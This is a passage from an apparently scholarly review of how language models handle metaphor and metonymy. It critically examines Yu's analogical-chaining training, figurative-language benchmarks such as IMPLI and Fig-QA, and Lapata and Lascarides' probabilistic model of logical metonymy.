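L_analog = Σ ‖z(w₁,m,m′) − z(w₂,m,m′)‖²

Suppose, for illustration, that vectors have only two numbers, and that the prototypes of two verbs start out like this:

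| Verb | With an object | With an idea | Offset, object to idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grasp" | (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (4, 1) |
| "steal" | (2, 4) | (5, 6) | (3, 2) |

For "grasp", the squared distance between the two senses is 4² + 1² = 17. Suppose an unrelated word, such as "soup", lies at (3, −1), a squared distance of 8 from "grasp" with an object. The associative loss is 17 − 8 = 9. If training moves "grasp" with an idea to (2, 1) and "soup" to (4, −3), the loss becomes 1 − 25 = −24. This brings the two senses of "grasp" close together without using "steal".

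Analogical training compares the offsets in the last column, (4, 1) and (3, 2). They differ by (1, −1), so the loss is 2. It drops to 0 if "steal" with an idea moves from (5, 6) to (6, 5), because both verbs then shift by (4, 1). This moves the two senses of "steal" further apart, from about 3.6 units to 4.1, but it makes the shift predictable. If "sell" with an object lies at (3, 2), one can place "sell" with an idea at (7, 3) without having seen any such use.

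### A misplaced minus sign

Yu's paper puts a minus sign in front of the sum in both losses and says that training minimises them. Minimising the losses as printed would do the opposite of what the text describes. In the example, the printed analogical loss would be −2 at the start and 0 once the offsets matched, so minimising it would drive the offsets apart and push the loss towards −100 and below. The printed associative loss would rise from −9 to +24 as the senses of "grasp" came together, so minimising it would separate them.

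The forms above, without the minus sign, are the ones that fit the text. They probably also fit what the program did, since training that scattered the offsets would be unlikely to raise accuracy as much as Yu reports. The sign may be left over from objectives like the earlier J, where it belongs because the logarithm of a share is negative.

The corrected forms still have weaknesses. The second term of the associative loss has no lower limit, so the network can keep reducing it by pushing unrelated words further apart. Objectives of this kind usually include a margin, a distance beyond which further separation no longer reduces the loss. The analogical loss has a degenerate solution in which every offset is zero, meaning that the two senses of every word coincide. A network could therefore minimize the analogical loss by bringing the senses of each word together, as the associative loss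 does.

### The largest gains

Analogical training gave higher average accuracy than associative training, and its advantage was greater where the two classes were further apart. Yu lists the three alternations that gained most:

| Alternation | Example | Associative | Analogical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTIFACT–ATTRIBUTE | "light box", "light colour" | 0.087 | 0.361 |
| SUBSTANCE–TIME | "waste food", "waste time" | 0.110 | 0.357 |
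| LOCATION–CONSEQUENCE | "reach a destination", "reach a goal" | 0.133 | 0.368 |

The figures are the share of trials answered correctly. Accuracy roughly quadrupled on the first alternation and about tripled on the other two. All three alternations pair a concrete class with an abstract one, and these gains are the paper's best evidence that a model can learn metaphorical patterns from examples.

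But Yu picked them out of fifty because their gains were the largest, so they overstate the usual gain. The other forty-seven alternations gained at most 23.5 percentage points, and the paper doesn't list them individually. The model still chose a wrong token in more than 63 per cent of trials on each of the three. The comparison is also with associative training alone. Without the plain model's accuracy on the same alternations, one can't tell how much of each gap comes from analogy helping and how much from the associative objective doing harm.

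Yu also ran the analogical objective for 24 passes through the data and the associative one for 8, and does not explain the difference. The comparison would be fair if the associative objective's accuracy on held-back sentences had stopped improving after 8 passes. Otherwise, some of the analogical objective's advantage could come from three times as much training on labelled senses. Running both objectives for 24 passes and reporting accuracy after each pass would be an easy way to settle this.

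### Why matching offsets should help at all

The result is surprising because nearest-vector scoring does not use offsets. In the example of "grasp" and "steal", even after analogical training, the target ("steal" with an idea) is 4.1 units from the right answer but only 3.2 from "grasp" with an idea, which would therefore be selected. This example suggests that the associative objective should do better on the test, because it shortens the distance that the test measures.

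A possible explanation is that, if a vector is the sum of a word part and a class part, the class part can change during the test. The program computes each candidate's vector inside the target's sentence, so a token for "steal" with an object may take on the class part for information when it is placed before "information". The candidate and target vectors would then have the same class part, and the candidate from the right verb would be nearest to the target. Analogical training rewards a clean separation of the two parts, because offsets match across verbs when the class adds the same amount to each verb's vector.

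The degenerate solution is another possible explanation. If all the offsets shrank towards zero, the right answer would move closer to the target and accuracy would rise, with no analogy involved. Yu could have distinguished between the two explanations by comparing the average length of the offsets before and after training, but does not report it.

### New words, old alternations

The test uses new words from alternations already covered in the extra training. At α = 0.8, the network trains on eighty verbs, nouns and adjectives from an alternation, such as the one between SUBSTANCE and TIME, with the class of every use labelled. It is then tested on twenty more words from the same alternation. This fits Yu's definition of systematic extension, but it gives no evidence about a metaphor that joins two classes for the first time. Testing that would require withholding whole alternations, training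 on forty-nine pairs of classes and testing on the fiftieth.

Yu and Xu's split has the same limit, since it holds out words but not patterns. Such patterns can vary between languages. In Yu and Xu's example, their trained model extends "spend" to produce "spend some time", but Hungarian speakers tend to say that they fill time.

### The parallelogram model and its limits

The geometry of analogical chaining comes from a 1973 theory by the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson. They proposed that people solve "A is to B as C is to what?" by taking the step from A to B and applying it to C, so that the answer D lies near B − A + C and the four points form a parallelogram. The idea became popular again around 2013, when computer scientists found that word2vec, a program that gives each word one fixed vector, often placed "queen" near king − man + woman. In Yu's version, A and B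 are the two senses of one word, and C and D are the two senses of another.

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, collected people's answers to several hundred such problems and compared them with the predictions from two sets of word vectors. The parallelogram rule was fairly good at predicting the most common answer. But a simpler rule, which ignored A and B and ranked words by their similarity to C, matched the whole range of answers better. With GloVe, the stronger set of vectors, the simpler rule gave a better rank to 57 per cent of the answers that the two rules ranked differently.

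People might have relied on similarity because inventing an answer is hard, so Peterson and colleagues also asked participants to rate how alike the relations in two word pairs were. The vectors predicted these ratings well for pairs like "farmer" and "tractor", where one uses the other, but their directions did not predict the ratings for contrasts such as "old" and "young". This bears on Yu's method, which assumes that one geometric rule suits all fifty alternations.

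In two further experiments, participants judged word pairs in ways that no fixed distance can reproduce. A distance is the same in both directions, but participants rated "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" 4.76 out of 7 in that order and 2.36 in the reverse order. With "angry : smile" first, both pairs seem to join a state to something that people in that state avoid doing. With "exhausted : run" first, running comes to mind as the cause of exhaustion, and smiling doesn't cause anger. Of 500 such comparisons, 75 changed significantly with the order, against about 25 expected by chance. Another rule of distances is that two points close to a third can't be far from each other. Yet people accept that nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and that mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but not that nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole. Nine of the twelve sets of this kind broke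 the rule.

In each case a pair of words stands in several relations at once, and a single difference vector can represent only one. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether vectors that change with context could avoid this problem. Yu's vectors change with context at first, but the method averages them over all of a word's uses in a class, so each word again has one point per class and one offset. For ANIMAL–HUMAN, the words "pig", "fox" and "shark" would all have to shift in the same way, although calling someone a pig, a fox or a shark attributes a different quality each time. The common offset can represent the move from animals to people, but not which quality carries over. The loss also cannot represent an extension that runs only one way, because swapping the two classes reverses both offsets and leaves the difference between them the same size.

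In a recent reply, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) defend the theory in part. They gave the same problems to six large language models and asked people to rate the models' answers and the human answers. Raters preferred the models' answers on average, and by a wider margin where those answers fitted the parallelogram better than the human ones. Similarity to C did not explain the models' advantage. On this account, the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, even if people often fail to produce good ones.

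The same study gives less support to the idea that models reason in parallelograms. When the researchers took vectors from inside four of the models, the fit to a parallelogram predicted human ratings much more weakly than it did with GloVe (standardised coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, against 0.19), and contextual embeddings did worse than vectors for isolated words. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce only a weak form of the structure that Yu's objective imposes.

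### Later work

Liu and colleagues also trained word vectors directly to fit the parallelogram. They built 123,454 analogies from 4,422 word pairs, leaving out any pair that occurred in the test answers, and learned one transformation of all the GloVe vectors that made the analogies fit better. After this, the answer a person had given ranked first among 2.2 million words in 9.8 per cent of cases, up from 4.8 per cent. As in SWORME, the test used new word pairs but largely familiar types of relation, because the training and test relations come from the same classification.

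Petersen and van der Plas (2023) trained language models on analogies between words. In *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, they found that a small amount of data was enough for models to approach human performance. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) notes that the base version of BERT improved in that study, while the larger version failed to learn. The survey also describes evidence that models solve some analogies from the association between C and D alone. Peterson and colleagues found that this shortcut matched people's answers.

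In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) come closest to testing relations outside the training set. They represent a relation such as "opposite" as a single vector and add it to a model's internal activity while the model processes a word. The vector starts as the summed output of about ten attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Training then adjusts this vector, on as few as 20 word pairs, but not the model's weights. For an unfamiliar relation, the method combines the vectors of 118 known relations, giving more weight to those that best predict the example pair.

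The test problems included forty "far" analogies, whose two halves come from distant domains, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to money". Without help, a LLaMA 3.1 model with eight billion parameters had the right word among its first five answers for 57.5 per cent of these problems, and the blended vector raised performance markedly. The result suggests that a model can handle a new relation as a mixture of familiar ones. However, these analogies relate different words. To handle a second sense of the same word, a model must also recognise that the word's meaning has changed.

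Later training on word senses and figurative phrases has mostly been associative. *CALE* (2025) trains models to judge whether two words in context express the same concept, even when the words differ. *IdioLink* (2026) trains models to place idioms close to literal phrases with the same meaning and far from similar-looking phrases with different meanings. Both objectives teach a model which meanings match, but neither includes the shift from one sense to another that several words share.

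Researchers can also describe the step in a prompt. *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models* (2025) instructs a model to map a concrete domain onto an abstract one and includes money and time among its example pairs. This requires no training, but the prompt supplies the pairing of domains, which Yu's models had to learn from how other words behave.

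## Gains on figurative-language benchmarks

Yu also gave the extra training to three existing language models: BERT-base, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion). If practice with sense alternations teaches a model how meanings extend, it should also help with figurative sentences in general. After analogical chaining, all three scored 0.6 to 6.5 percentage points higher overall on two public benchmarks, IMPLI and Fig-QA.

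### IMPLI and Fig-QA

Both benchmarks use natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. *IMPLI* (Stowe, Utama and Gurevych, 2022) pairs sentences that contain a metaphor or an idiom with sentences that do or do not follow from them. For example, "he paid for the costs for the accident" follows from "he absorbed the costs for the accident", but "he absorbed the sunlight after the accident" does not. The sunlight sentence repeats "absorbed" and most of the other words but uses the verb in its physical sense, so a model that relies only on shared words would wrongly judge that it follows.

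IMPLI has 25,860 pairs, but only 1,045 contain metaphors, and the rest contain idioms. The metaphors were also easier from the start. Stowe and colleagues tested RoBERTa, an improved variant of BERT, after training it on a general set of inference pairs. The larger version correctly judged 87 per cent of the hand-written true metaphor pairs and 84 per cent of the false ones, compared with 89 and 35 per cent for the hand-written idiom pairs. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the same or similar metaphors had probably appeared in ordinary text the models were trained on.

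*Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) introduced Fig-QA. Crowd workers were asked to invent metaphors that people would understand but that would rarely appear online, and they wrote them in pairs with opposite meanings. "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" means that she was committed, and the same sentence with "plywood" means that she was not. Each answer is right for one metaphor and wrong for its partner, so a model that always picks the likelier-sounding answer gets exactly half the items right. Early models came close to doing this. GPT-3's preference between two answers after reading the metaphor correlated at 0.74 with its preference without the metaphor.

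Ten volunteers answered 94.42 per cent of the 1,146 Fig-QA test items correctly. The largest GPT-3 model reached 68.41 per cent without training on the task, and RoBERTa reached 90.32 per cent after training on 8,016 other Fig-QA items.

Fig-QA tests something different from SWORME. Many of its items are similes in which every word keeps its usual sense. To decide whether a comfortable mattress is like sleeping on a cloud or on rocks, a model needs to know about clouds and rocks, but no word moves to a new semantic class. A better score on such items is therefore not clear evidence of a better grasp of how word meanings extend.

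### Scores after chaining

Yu trained each model in two stages. The first stage, chaining, used the SWORME words that stay whole at α = 0.8, with either the associative or the analogical objective. The second stage used the benchmark's training set, and a small classifier on top of the model gave the answer. A comparison version skipped the chaining stage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

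| Model | Chaining | IMPLI metaphors | IMPLI idioms | Fig-QA, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 80.15 | 69.72 | 86.05 |
| | associative | 78.60 | 72.33 | 85.51 |
| | analogical | 85.04 | 74.98 | 87.84 |
| GPT2-XL | none | 77.56 | 61.45 | 73.90 |
| | associative | 77.31 | 64.72 | 73.82 |
| | analogical | 79.96 | 66.20 | 77.03 |
| LLaMA-7B | none | 87.85 | 84.93 | 89.10 |
| | associative | 88.95 | 80.01 | 83.39 |
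| | analogical | 91.62 | 87.90 | 89.74 |

Analogical chaining raised all nine scores, while associative chaining lowered six of them. The largest drop was LLaMA's on Fig-QA, from 89.10 to 83.39. Yu suspects that the associative objective pushes related senses so close together that the model loses other information about the sentence. The objective also has no lower limit, which may have contributed.

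BERT and GPT2-XL improved more on idioms than on metaphors. Yu argues that this is because many idioms are also regular extensions of meaning, such as "storm" for a difficult situation. BERT gave a probability of 0.76 that "How have you weathered the storm?" implies "How have you calmed the storm?" without chaining, and 0.30 after analogical chaining. Yu describes the shift in meaning as one from natural phenomena to states of mind. The nearest pair of CoreLex classes, PHENOMENON–STATE, is among the fifty alternations, so this success may involve a pattern the model had already been trained on.

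The IMPLI figures need some caution because Yu doesn't give the number of metaphor pairs in the evaluation set. BERT's gain of 4.89 points would amount to about 51 pairs if the set held all 1,045, but about five if it held a tenth of them. The overall IMPLI scores are also inconsistent. Each is a weighted average of the metaphor and idiom scores, and the weights should be the same every time. But metaphors would have to make up about 3 per cent of the test set to produce GPT2-XL's overall score without chaining (61.99) and about 17 per cent to produce its score after analogical chaining (68.48), which can't both be true of the same test set.

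### Visual, social and ironic items

Liu and colleagues sorted the Fig-QA test items by the knowledge they require, and an item can belong to more than one category. Visual items, a subset of the items about objects, depend on properties such as brightness and colour. Social items require knowledge of how people feel and react. The changes after analogical chaining, in percentage points, were as follows.

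| Category | Share of test items | BERT | GPT2-XL | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 68% | +0.20 | −0.17 | +2.74 |
| Visual (part of objects) | 15% | +6.75 | +5.99 | +2.35 |
| Social | 28% | −2.03 | −1.11 | −0.38 |
| Cultural | 17% | +0.44 | +4.50 | −1.09 |
| All items | 100% | +1.79 | +3.13 | +0.64 |

BERT and GPT2-XL gained the most on visual metaphors, each answering ten or eleven more of the roughly 169 items correctly. LLaMA gained slightly more on objects in general. All three models got worse on social items. Yu doesn't explain this pattern, which is unexpected because many of the fifty sense alternations the models practiced on involve people, mental states and social groups.

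The category scores are also hard to reconcile with the overall scores. GPT2-XL's accuracy fell slightly on objects, which make up two thirds of the test, and fell on social items. Its rise on cultural items would add only about 0.75 points to the overall score, yet that score rose by 3.13 points.

LLaMA's overall gain of 0.64 points is about seven questions out of 1,146. A score near 89 per cent on that many questions has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, and Yu reports no repeated runs for these results, so the gain could easily be chance. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, scored 90.32 without chaining, higher than LLaMA's 89.74 with analogical chaining.

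Chaining didn't improve performance on irony. LLaMA wrongly took "The place was as joyful as a funeral" to imply that the place was joyful, with a probability of 0.57 before the chaining stage and 0.55 after it. Liu and colleagues had found that people also make mistakes on such items, for example when a girl is "as bubbly as still water". Yu suggests treating irony as an extension of a word to its opposite, but leaves this to future work. Chaining did correct LLaMA's answer on whether an imagination as broad as the sky is vivid, but only narrowly, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.39 to 0.53.

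A more basic limitation is that every model, with or without chaining, also trained on the benchmark's own examples, so it had practised on the same kind of sentences as those in the test. The three models had also learned from ordinary text, where they could have seen the test words used figuratively, a possibility SWORME guards against. The comparison does show that analogical chaining helped these models, but it can't show that chaining gave them the ability to extend words to new domains.

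### The same items in literal words

A score on metaphors is easier to interpret beside a score on the same items in literal language. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) makes this comparison for seven open models with no further training: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B.

The models answered 4,315 items from five datasets. Besides IMPLI and Fig-QA, these were Figurative-NLI, in which the two sentences often differ by a single verb; FLUTE, whose sentences GPT-3 drafted and people corrected; and Meta4XNLI, which takes sentence pairs from existing inference datasets and marks the metaphors in them, such as "The Great Depression hit California hard". The sentences in every dataset except Meta4XNLI were produced by swapping literal and metaphorical wording.

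Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tried several prompts on each model and got the best results from one that explained the task at length and gave two solved examples. They call it a chain-of-thought prompt, but that term usually means asking a model to write out its reasoning. Here the model had to answer yes or no within five tokens, so the scores reflect immediate judgements.

For the literal version, they asked another model, Cohere's Command R+, to rewrite each metaphorical sentence without metaphors, and they kept the original answers. All seven models scored lower on average on the literal versions, though scores should have risen if metaphor were the hard part. In the paper's headline comparison, the larger Qwen model averaged 92.11 per cent on metaphors and 85.85 per cent on the literal versions.

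Those two averages don't cover the same datasets. The metaphor average of 92.11 leaves out Fig-QA, the model's lowest metaphor score, and the literal average of 85.85 leaves out Meta4XNLI, its highest literal score. Over all five datasets, the averages are 90.74 and 86.41, which reduces the gap from 6.3 points to 4.3. The averages for the smaller Qwen model and both Gemma models have the same error. The Llama 3.3 averages (89.93 and 86.26) do cover all five datasets, so the finding still holds after the correction.

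The four smaller models behaved differently on Fig-QA, where the crowd workers had tried to write original metaphors. All four scored 1.5 to 7.3 points higher on the literal versions than on the metaphors, while the three larger models scored lower on the literal versions. Inventive metaphors therefore seem to have been an obstacle for the smaller models that the larger ones had largely overcome.

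### Shared words and sentence length

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri point to surface features, above all the number of words that the two sentences share, to explain why a large model would do better with the metaphor. They measured this overlap with Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. The scores in the table are for the larger Qwen model.

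| Dataset | Score, metaphor | Score, literal | Distance, metaphor | Distance, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.43 | 88.58 | 6.07 | 24.22 |
| IMPLI | 95.04 | 87.57 | 12.37 | 35.21 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.47 | 88.63 | 101.44 | 108.42 |
| FLUTE | 87.50 | 86.69 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.24 | 80.57 | 27.31 | 36.32 |

Rewriting increased the distance between the sentences in all five datasets. IMPLI and Figurative-NLI, where it grew most, also had the largest falls in accuracy. FLUTE doesn't fit this pattern well, since its distance grew by more than half but its score hardly changed. The link between distance and accuracy is even weaker across datasets. Meta4XNLI has by far the largest distances, yet the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Longer sentences also need more changes, whatever words they share, and Meta4XNLI's sentences are about twice as long as the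 others.

Sentence length explains even less. The literal versions are only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens longer on average, a small difference to account for a seven-point fall. Among the datasets, Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest scores.

Shared words could give a model a shortcut. It might accept any pair of sentences that look alike, as Stowe and colleagues found that RoBERTa tended to do. This can't be the main reason for a score of 95.04 per cent on IMPLI, because about 280 of the 668 items are false pairs written to look like true ones. The model with that score made 33 errors, so even if all of them were on false pairs, it rejected nearly nine tenths of those pairs.

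Alternatively, two sentences that differ in one word may be easier to compare because the model has only one change of meaning to judge. The benchmark would then be easy, but the answers would still be meaningful. Separate results for true and false pairs would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri do not report them.

### Faults in the literal versions

The strongest objection to the study is that a language model wrote the literal sentences and nobody corrected them before the test. Some of these rewrites changed the right answer. In one item, the original sentence describes a woman as Chanel's muse for seven years, and the rewrite describes her as having worked as a model for the company. The item's second sentence is that she was Chanel's muse, which follows from the original but not from the rewrite. The Qwen model was therefore correct to reject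 it, but was marked wrong because the test kept the original answer.

Other rewritten sentences kept a metaphor or added one. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" was rewritten to describe a "very sharp" mind, which is still a metaphor. The rewrite also lost part of the original meaning, because the second sentence requires that she remember everything, however insignificant, and an excellent memory doesn't imply that.

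Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found these faults themselves when they examined the 375 items (8.7 per cent of the total) that the larger Qwen model got right with the metaphor and wrong without it. The paper doesn't give the number of items with each fault. The scores imply that the model also got about 168 items right only in the literal version, which makes the net loss about 207 items. If faulty rewriting caused a little over half of the 375 losses, and the gains were genuine, the gap would disappear.

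The researchers also had Mistral 7B write a set of literal sentences, which they discarded because models did worse on it. With the best prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 76.67 per cent on Mistral's sentences and 79.59 per cent on Command R+'s, and Mistral 7B showed nearly the same difference. Changing the model that wrote the literal sentences therefore moved scores by about three points, almost as much as the gap between metaphorical and literal versions.

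The results are good evidence that large models no longer do much worse on the metaphors in these benchmarks than on plain language. They are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models' apparent understanding comes from surface features, learning from the examples in the prompt, and linguistic knowledge. It is also unclear how linguistic knowledge differs from understanding, since knowing that "absorb" can apply to costs is linguistic knowledge.

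### Associations that persist across contexts

A model could also do well by relying on a word's usual associations and ignoring the sentence around it. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025). They used MUNCH, a dataset of metaphorical sentences from news, fiction, academic writing and conversation. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), MUNCH includes over 10,000 suitable human-written paraphrases and 1,500 unsuitable ones.

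Each of about 2,900 MUNCH sentences has one marked metaphorical word, such as "appealed" in a sentence about a council's legal appeal. The model listed twenty literal substitutes for the word, once given the sentence and once given only the word. Ye and colleagues scored an item 1 if the two lists shared any word. Otherwise, the score was the highest GloVe similarity between a word on one list and a word on the other. They call the average the Anchor Score, and they ran the same test in reverse, from literal words to metaphorical ones.

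On a scale of 0 to 100, scores for metaphorical to literal ranged from 72.86 for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 81.55 for o3-mini, and scores for literal to metaphorical ranged from 65.09 for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 78.92 for GPT-4. When Ye and colleagues examined the less conventional metaphors separately for DeepSeek-R1, scores were lower, but the two lists still shared a word in more than half the cases. They conclude that a metaphorical word has stable associations that context does not remove, which may help with familiar metaphors but mislead with new ones.

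However, the measure is lenient, because two lists of twenty words get full marks if they share a single word. If a model chose each list at random from the same 200 plausible substitutes, the lists would still share at least one word about 89 per cent of the time. Lists with no shared word also get partial credit for the best of 400 possible pairings. Scores in the seventies are therefore compatible with context changing most of each list. Many words in MUNCH also have conventional metaphorical meanings, and for those a competent speaker would give some of the same substitutes with or without the sentence. Ye and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean that a model ignores context, but they have no human scores for comparison.

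They also tested whether models could detect metaphors in scrambled sentences. They replaced the metaphorical word with a near-synonym of the wrong part of speech, so that "appealed" became "complainant" in "The council complainant by case stated". This raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 28.68 to 46.41 per cent and GPT-4's from 34.73 to 43.74. The models seem to treat bad grammar as a sign of metaphor. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the Anchor Scores, because the metaphors in the altered sentences are no clearer than those in the originals. But the test measures metaphor detection, and a model can understand "appealed" without classifying it as a metaphor.

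In another experiment, the models chose among four interpretations of a Fig-QA phrase, one correct and three expressing the opposite meaning. For a blanket "as insulating as a wet tissue", the options were one sentence about not being warm and three about being warm. All seven models scored between 46 and 52 per cent, which Ye and colleagues describe as close to chance, although random choice among four options would give 25 per cent. It is also odd that o3-mini and an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored about the same, given that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's larger models got over 80 per cent on Fig-QA items with two possible answers. A fault in the items or the scoring that affected about half the items would produce such a pattern, so this result is weak evidence that the models misunderstand the metaphors.

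### Tests of newer models

Published tests of metaphor use models that trail the current leaders. In text-only studies, the strongest model tested is often GPT-4, GPT-4o or an open model of moderate size. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares people's ratings of figurative sentences with those of GPT-4 and several open models, the largest of which has 31 billion parameters.

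Some older results were already strong. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023), GPT-4 wrote its own interpretations of metaphors from literature. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports that human judges preferred them to interpretations by college students. Writing an interpretation is a harder test than choosing between two answers, because the model has no options to use as clues.

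The clearest text results for more recent models concern idioms. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested whether models could identify an idiom's figurative meaning in context in 18 languages. GPT-5.2 scored between 94.7 and 98.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 96.5 and 99.7, depending on the language group and type of context. Idioms have fixed meanings that dictionaries record, so these scores reflect wide knowledge of languages more than the ability to work out a new sense.

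The lowest scores for recent models come from a test with images. *M3R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 advertisements and social media posts that combine a picture with text. Models had to decide whether each item contained a metaphor, name the thing described and the thing it was compared to, and classify the sentiment. GPT-5.5 got all four answers right for 18.4 per cent of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 12.4 per cent.

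These figures are weak evidence of how well such models understand metaphors in general. Jiang and colleagues had five models label a larger collection and kept the items on which no three of them agreed. GPT-5.5 was one of the five, so the selection favoured items that it was likely to get wrong. The scoring also requires answers to match the annotators' wording closely. For an advertisement that presents a solar farm as a flowing river, an answer about low-carbon development counts as wrong, even if the model has understood the message. A model with eight billion parameters reached 37.9 per cent after training on about 9,000 examples labelled in the same format, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning what the annotators wanted.

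### Evidence that would show generalisation

As with SWORME itself, a gain would count as generalisation only if it appeared on metaphors whose sense alternations were absent from the extra training. IMPLI and Fig-QA items are not labelled for semantic class, so no one knows how many of them use one of the fifty alternations. With such labels, a researcher could, for example, withhold SUBSTANCE–TIME from the extra training and test the model on sentences about wasting or spending time.

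The test would also need true and false pairs that are equally similar in wording, with a separate score for each kind. RoBERTa scored 89 per cent on true hand-written idiom pairs and 35 per cent on false ones, and a single average would have hidden its tendency to accept pairs that looked similar.

Each metaphor would also need a literal counterpart written by a person, with the correct answer rechecked afterward. The model should answer both versions before and after the extra training. If analogical chaining raised its score by five points on both the metaphors and the literal sentences, the model would have improved at inference in general rather than at metaphor.

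Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three small Qwen3 models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that links several words on a board. The two smallest improved substantially on reasoning tests that had nothing to do with the game. Training on word associations can therefore raise scores for reasons unrelated to word meaning, so Yu's gains would be more convincing if a comparison group trained for as long on another language task did not make the same gains.

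## Tests of metonymy: unstated events and containers for contents

Yu counted shifts between close semantic classes as metonymy. Other researchers have tested metonymy more directly, mostly with phrases like "begin the book", which leave an event unstated, and "drink the bottle", which name a container to mean its contents. Most of these tests use ordinary words, but a 2026 experiment with invented nouns comes closer to showing whether a model has learned the pattern.

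### Reading times for "finished the book"

"Begin the book" is an example of logical metonymy in the strict sense, which psycholinguists also call complement coercion. Readers spend longer on a sentence like "Mary finished the cigarette" than on one that names the event, like "Mary finished smoking the cigarette". McElree, Traxler and colleagues reported this in 2001, and Traxler's group found a similar delay in a 2002 eye-tracking study. The usual explanation is that readers need extra time to work out the missing event.

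In 2022 Gu compared GPT-2 models' surprisal at "the book" in "The student finished the book about learning how to sail" and in the same sentence with "read" as the verb. Surprisal was higher after "finished", which matches the human delay. But a model would probably show the same difference without inferring the missing event, reading, because "read" limits the next noun to a few kinds of thing, whereas "finished" can come before almost anything.

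### Ranking the possible events

In Pustejovsky's account, the missing event comes from the noun's entry, but the account doesn't include a way to tell which of several events is most likely. Lapata and Lascarides (2003), in *A Probabilistic Account of Logical Metonymy*, built a program that ranks the possible events by likelihood, using counts from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English.

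Searching a corpus for sentences that state the event doesn't work. For "begin the coffee", the corpus has only four such sentences. Two are about beginning to pour coffee, one is about serving it and one is about dispensing it, but none is about drinking it. Lapata and Lascarides explain this by the principle that speakers are brief. Someone who means "begin drinking the coffee" can say "begin the coffee", so people have the least reason to mention the most likely event. The corpus has 35 examples of beginning a book with no event named and 17 with one. For beginning a sandwich, it has four examples with no event named and none with one.

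Their model gets around the problem by splitting the phrase in two. Let v be the verb (such as "enjoy"), o its object ("film") and e the missing event ("watching"). The probability of all three together is

P(e, o, v) = P(e) · P(v | e) · P(o | e, v)

The last term is the difficult one, because it requires sentences that contain all three words. Lapata and Lascarides replace it with P(o | e), on the assumption that people watch films about as often whether or not they enjoy it. With f for a count in the corpus and N for the total number of verbs, the formula becomes

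P(e, o, v) ≈ f(v, e) · f(o, e) / (N · f(e))

The program therefore needs to know only how often people enjoy doing e, how often they do e to films, and how common e is in general. For "enjoy the film", four verbs occur among the ten commonest in both lists:

| Event | Count with "enjoy" | Count with "film" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| make | 27 | 176 | 4,752 |
| watch | 42 | 65 | 2,730 |
| see | 24 | 89 | 2,136 |
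| use | 17 | 21 | 357 |

"Make" has the largest product, but it is also a very common verb, and dividing by f(e) corrects for that. Suppose "make" occurs 200,000 times in the corpus, "see" 180,000 times and "watch" 20,000 times. The scores are then 0.024 for "make", 0.012 for "see" and 0.137 for "watch", so the highest-scoring reading is "enjoy watching the film". N is the same for every event, so it doesn't affect the order. A direct search would have favoured "make", because the corpus has three sentences about enjoying making a film and only one about enjoying watching one.

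The rankings for other phrases are mostly sensible:

| Phrase | Likeliest events, in order |
|---|---|
| begin the book | read, write, appear in, publish, leaf through |
| enjoy the book | read, write, browse through, look through, publish |
| begin the sandwich | bite into, eat, munch, unpack, make |
| begin the cigarette | smoke, roll, light, take, twitch |

Reading and writing are almost tied for "begin the book", but reading is about three times as likely as writing for "enjoy the book", if the published scores are natural logarithms, as their size suggests. The verb therefore matters as well as the noun. In an extended version that also includes the subject, writing is the most likely event when an author starts a book, and reading is the most likely when a student does.

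To test the model, Lapata and Lascarides paired each of twelve verbs with five nouns and chose a likely, a middling and an unlikely event for each pair. Sixty people then rated how well a sentence stating the event paraphrased the original. For "Jean enjoyed the city", the events were living in the city, coming to it and cutting it. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the average ratings, compared with 0.42 for a simpler version that left out the verb and used only what people do to the noun.

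Lapata and Lascarides compare the 0.64 with the agreement between people, 0.74, which they treat as an upper limit. But a model that predicted the average rating perfectly would score well above 0.74, because that figure measures how well one person's noisy ratings match the average of everyone else's. Including absurd paraphrases such as cutting a city makes a high correlation easier to reach, since a model gets credit for ranking nonsense below sensible paraphrases.

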